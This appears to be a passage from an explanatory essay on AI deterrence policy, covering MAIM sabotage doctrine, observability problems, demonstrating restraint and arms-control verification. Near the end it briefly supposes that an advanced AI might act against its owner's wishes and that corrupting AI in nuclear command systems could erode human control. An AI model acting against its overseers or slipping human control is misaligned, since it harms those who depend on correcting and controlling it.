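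Critics also complain that MAIM has no clear red line. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts it with nuclear deterrence, where everyone would recognise the attack that called for a response. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague lines can deter too. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, but they haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has shut down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that vague lines deter, since other countries may not have wanted to shut it down.

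### The observability objection

MAIM can work only if rivals can see each other's progress. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that they can't see it well enough.

Governments can try to count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms, the design of models and how efficiently they learn from data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost much less to develop than leading American models, and senior American officials said they were surprised. An advance may also come too quickly for an intelligence service to notice it, convince its government and prepare a response. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, some at several sites, which gives foreign spies a lot to watch.

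The spying itself can cause trouble. An agent who reports on a rival's progress can also steal its methods, and the rival cannot know which the agent was sent to do. Both sides also have a reason to plant false information that makes them look less advanced. (Khrushchev wanted the Americans to overestimate his missiles, but a state that fears sabotage would rather be underestimated.)

Arnold worries about mistakes in both directions. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and wrongly conclude that it is rushing to build superintelligence, or they might miss a new type of model and do nothing.

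False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is making such a dash. Suppose also that an intelligence service would detect a real dash 80 per cent of the time, and would raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when there was none. An alarm would then have only about a 30 per cent chance of being real. A government would still have reason to attack if it thought domination by its rival would be more than about 3.4 times as bad as the conflict that sabotage would start. The rival can make the same calculation and may strike first for fear of being attacked by mistake, as in Schelling's story of the burglar and the householder.

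Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They argue that governments will spy on each other and prepare sabotage with or without a doctrine, so it is better to have agreed limits, regular talks and small early interventions that warn a rival before anyone takes drastic action. They also say that under most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They hope the threat of sabotage will persuade governments to accept inspections, which would improve visibility.

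They are right that MAIM did not create the problem, but a doctrine can still make it worse. If governments see early sabotage as legitimate self-defence, they will probably act on weaker evidence. MAIM also depends on AI projects staying visible, yet it gives their owners a strong reason to hide them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hiding or protecting a project is expensive and that rivals would treat it as a sign of hostile intent. These drawbacks might discourage a cautious state, but they would do less to stop one that believed its project would give it control of the world.

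Other researchers would rather make sabotage less effective. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. Resilience resembles a second-strike force, since a state that can survive an attack has less reason to panic over a doubtful warning. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation, because nobody could stop a project that was immune to sabotage. The two approaches are hard to combine, and the choice between them depends on whether a mistaken attack or an unstoppable project is the greater danger.

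### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can already learn a good deal about the buildings and machines used for AI. The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images and public documents to estimate the computing capacity of large data centres. A large group of AI chips is about as hard to hide as other heavy industry. It needs a lot of power, cooling and networking, and the chips come from a small number of suppliers (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

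But an observer outside the building cannot tell whether the chips are being used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or do work for the army. The amount of computing power is also an uncertain guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek achieved more with less of it, and Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities without another training run if it is given more computing power to reason with. A government that knew the size of every data centre could still miss the best unreleased models. Few outsiders knew what Anthropic's unreleased models could do to lattice-based encryption until the company published its papers.

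Nuclear weapons were easier to detect than superintelligence would be. Aircraft caught traces of the first Soviet test on paper filters, but some senior American officials still refused to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb until they saw more evidence. Rehman expects no comparable way to detect superintelligence, which might be in use for some time before people agreed on what it was.

Inspectors could also settle some nuclear questions by measurement. Fujimoto and Benz describe how a treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Researchers can study the inside of an AI model, but they don't yet have a test that experts on both sides would accept as proof that the model was harmless.

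### Showing limits as well as strength

A leading state might try to prove that it won't use its lead to destroy its rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could do this if it developed AI that gave it overwhelming power. They find that most ordinary ways of making such a promise believable would fail.

In a simplified version of their model, the United States would lose 20 in a preventive war, and an aggressive American government would gain 100 by dominating its rival. A restrained government would sacrifice up to 20 in advance to reassure the rival and avoid the war. An aggressive one would sacrifice up to 120, because it would also get the chance to dominate the rival later. So making a sacrifice in advance does not show that a government is restrained.

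A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its promise works better, but here it would have to be at least 100. Damage to America's reputation is unlikely to be that large. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that dominated the world would have little to fear from foreign disapproval. New leaders may also take over, or power may change the current ones.

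Patell and Guest therefore consider larger and stranger penalties. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. An American government with overwhelming power might take them back, but it would have to do so while attacking its rival.

The United States could also try to make certain attacks impossible. "Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" are mechanisms in the hardware that runs AI. In theory, they could stop a model from having abilities that threaten other countries. The technology may take several years to develop. It cannot easily separate dangerous abilities from useful ones, since a model that is good at physics and engineering may help design a weapon even if it has had no military training. The rival would also need to know that the United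 States had no undeclared chips that lacked the mechanism.

Limits on weapons may be easier to design. A missile could disable itself on entering a particular country's airspace, because it only has to detect its location. A missile that fires only after an enemy attack has to detect whether one has happened, and both sides would have reasons to feed it false information. Either kind of restricted weapon would reassure others only if such weapons made up a large part of the arsenal.

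Some milder measures would require only rule changes. Congress could restrict the president's power to strike first, and the Pentagon could stop withholding information about AI-designed weapons from most members of the congressional committees that oversee secret programmes. But Patell and Guest warn that rivals might infer from new rules for such weapons that the weapons were coming, since a promise not to use a capability can reveal that it exists.

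Their conclusion is more hopeful when the rival is uncertain. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can give a country overwhelming power, a 50 per cent chance that the United States will get that power first, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then use it to destroy China's independence. Multiplying these gives an overall danger of 10 per cent. If American restraint lowered the last figure to 20 per cent, the danger would fall to 5 per cent, which might be enough to make a preventive war look foolish. Restraint is therefore most useful early, while the rival still has these doubts.

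### Inspections that reveal too much

Most of these promises would need inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections are the main obstacle to arms control. A state has to let its rival see enough to confirm it is keeping the agreement, but not so much that the rival learns how to defeat that state. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, both sides will keep arming even though an agreement would save them money. As the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* explains, information collected to monitor an agreement can also reveal other weapons or targets.

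The problem is smaller for some weapons than for others. Satellites can count missile silos. But a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector has to go inside the factory and may see valuable trade secrets. In their chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. This would be difficult when military and civilian systems can run the same model on the same chips.

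Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would warn each other before any training run above a certain size and allow monitoring of it, but neither would have to limit its work. He thinks such an agreement is plausible if both expect to keep making progress and neither thinks a small lead would last. If the leader expected a decisive and permanent advantage, it would refuse to give warning.

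Even checking the size of a training run could expose a lot, because inspectors might need to know how many chips a company had, how it connected them and when it used them. From this they could learn how the company trained its models, which sites did military work and how quickly the country could increase its computing power. If the two governments were also threatening to sabotage each other's projects, the inspection records would help each choose targets.

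Better monitoring tools do not necessarily help, because AI could use the same data both to detect more cheating and to extract more secrets, including from records collected years earlier. Daley describes a cycle in which a state that fears spying restricts access, the other side becomes less certain and demands more access, and the first state then fears spying even more.

Governments have reached a similar deadlock before. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

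Daley wants monitoring systems that disclose only what the agreement requires and let the inspected side check what they have recorded. Cryptography may help, because hardware could prove that a training run stayed below a limit without disclosing how the run worked. But nobody has shown that such a system would withstand a hostile government, and it could not stop that government from learning more through ordinary spying. The warning would also have to come while the model was still in training. Scientists spent two decades developing ways to monitor a nuclear test ban, far longer than recent leads in AI have lasted.

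### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Rehman thinks nuclear history is useful here but easy to overuse. The bombing of Hiroshima showed the whole world at once what the new weapon could do, but there might be no similar moment for a very powerful AI. Electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread through the economy, and the countries that gained most were often those that used them best. An early lead in AI may therefore matter less than an early atomic bomb did.

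Private companies also do most of the work on AI, whereas governments ran the early bomb projects. The companies may resist government orders, sell widely or fail to protect their secrets. Rivals may not care whether a company or a government built a system. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as evidence of American state power, much as Chinese officials later saw Mythos.

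Unlike a bomb, an advanced AI might also act against its owner's wishes. Rehman adds a danger with no close Cold War parallel. States that try to deceive or corrupt the AI in each other's nuclear command systems might damage the parts of it that keep it under human control.

He doubts that AI will end nuclear deterrence. He expects the contest between hiding and finding weapons to continue, but faster, with each side gaining the advantage for a time. This could make governments build more weapons and spy more aggressively. But an attacker that cannot be sure whether it has found the real submarines or decoys has good reason not to strike.
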